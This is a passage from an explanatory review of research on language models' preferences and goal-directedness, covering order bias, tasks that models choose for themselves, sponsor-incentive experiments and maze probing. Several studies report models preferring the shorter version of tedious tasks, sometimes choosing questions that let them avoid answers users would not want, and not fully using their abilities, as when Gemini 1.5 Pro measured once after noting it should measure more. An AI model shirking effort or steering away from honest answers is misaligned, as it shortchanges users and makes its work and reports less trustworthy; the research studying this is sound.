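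Some models favour whichever option comes first. Researchers usually ask each question in both orders and average the results, but a model that always answers "A" then appears to choose each outcome half the time, as an indifferent model would. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found one model whose near-even choices in matters of taste could have come from either order bias or indifference. Translating the paper's 18 moral dilemmas into English also moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average, and changed which option a model favoured in two to six of the dilemmas. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read token probabilities as stable preferences only if two labels for the same option get the same probability.

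All these studies cover only hypothetical choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start work on whatever they picked. In one test, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and this gap was larger in more capable models. In another test, models chose which of two questions to answer. When the questions were otherwise similar, the estimated chance of a model choosing one whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear was about 14 per cent.

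More capable models again produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 for the questions. When Wang and colleagues left out six models that strongly preferred one position, the correlation was −0.60. For a set of professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the full results, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. The full results are a fair measure of coherence, but part of the improvement may come from larger models reading the options more evenly rather than having clearer values.

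Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these preferences are emergent, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and have no evident reason to teach them to avoid it. They couldn't test where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before later training. Having to do the task gives the choice a consequence, but it doesn't show that the model chose for the sake of that consequence.

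### Whether a preferred outcome changes the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to testing that. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices about public policies and about saving lives across religions, species and countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model produced entries in pairs, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

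| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort against not doing so | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, since a plain request for effort improved their work.

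The sponsor's promise had some effect on the models, since their work got worse when the promise was to fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, and a learnt reaction to harmful requests would explain the result without any weighing of outcomes. Their experiment covers only the quality of writing, and they cite earlier work in which preferences did predict models' refusals and advice on donations. Still, the models had a direct opportunity to bring about an outcome that they reliably chose when comparing descriptions, and they didn't use it. A utility function that predicts 94 per cent of those choices can evidently be almost useless for predicting what a model will work for.

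### Working towards a given goal

Developers mostly want models to pursue the goals in their prompts. A model may fail at this because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

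In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. Everitt and colleagues estimated the model's skill at measuring by having it measure single blocks in a separate task. Suppose there are four blocks and this skill would let the model build towers averaging 16.8 cm. A random pair averages 15 cm, so the model could improve on that by 1.8 cm. If its towers average 16.2 cm, it improves by 1.2 cm and scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

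"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models in spring 2025 to see how fully they use their abilities towards a given goal. Most scored below 1, which represents full use, on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a general trait, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

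A model with a low score isn't fully pursuing the goal in the prompt, but it may still be pursuing others. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught it to keep answers short or finish quickly. One could then say that a model which takes too few measurements is maximising some mixture of height and brevity, but this repeats the trivial argument unless someone specifies the mixture in advance and tests it on new tasks.

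In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games.

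They then trained a small separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. For the best maze size, this network identified about 76 per cent of squares correctly and placed the model's position and the goal near their true locations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Chance would produce some of this agreement, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves lead closer to any goal that isn't in the same row or column.

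The reconstruction also doesn't show that the model uses this map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a maze where the goal or the model's position was different, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text.
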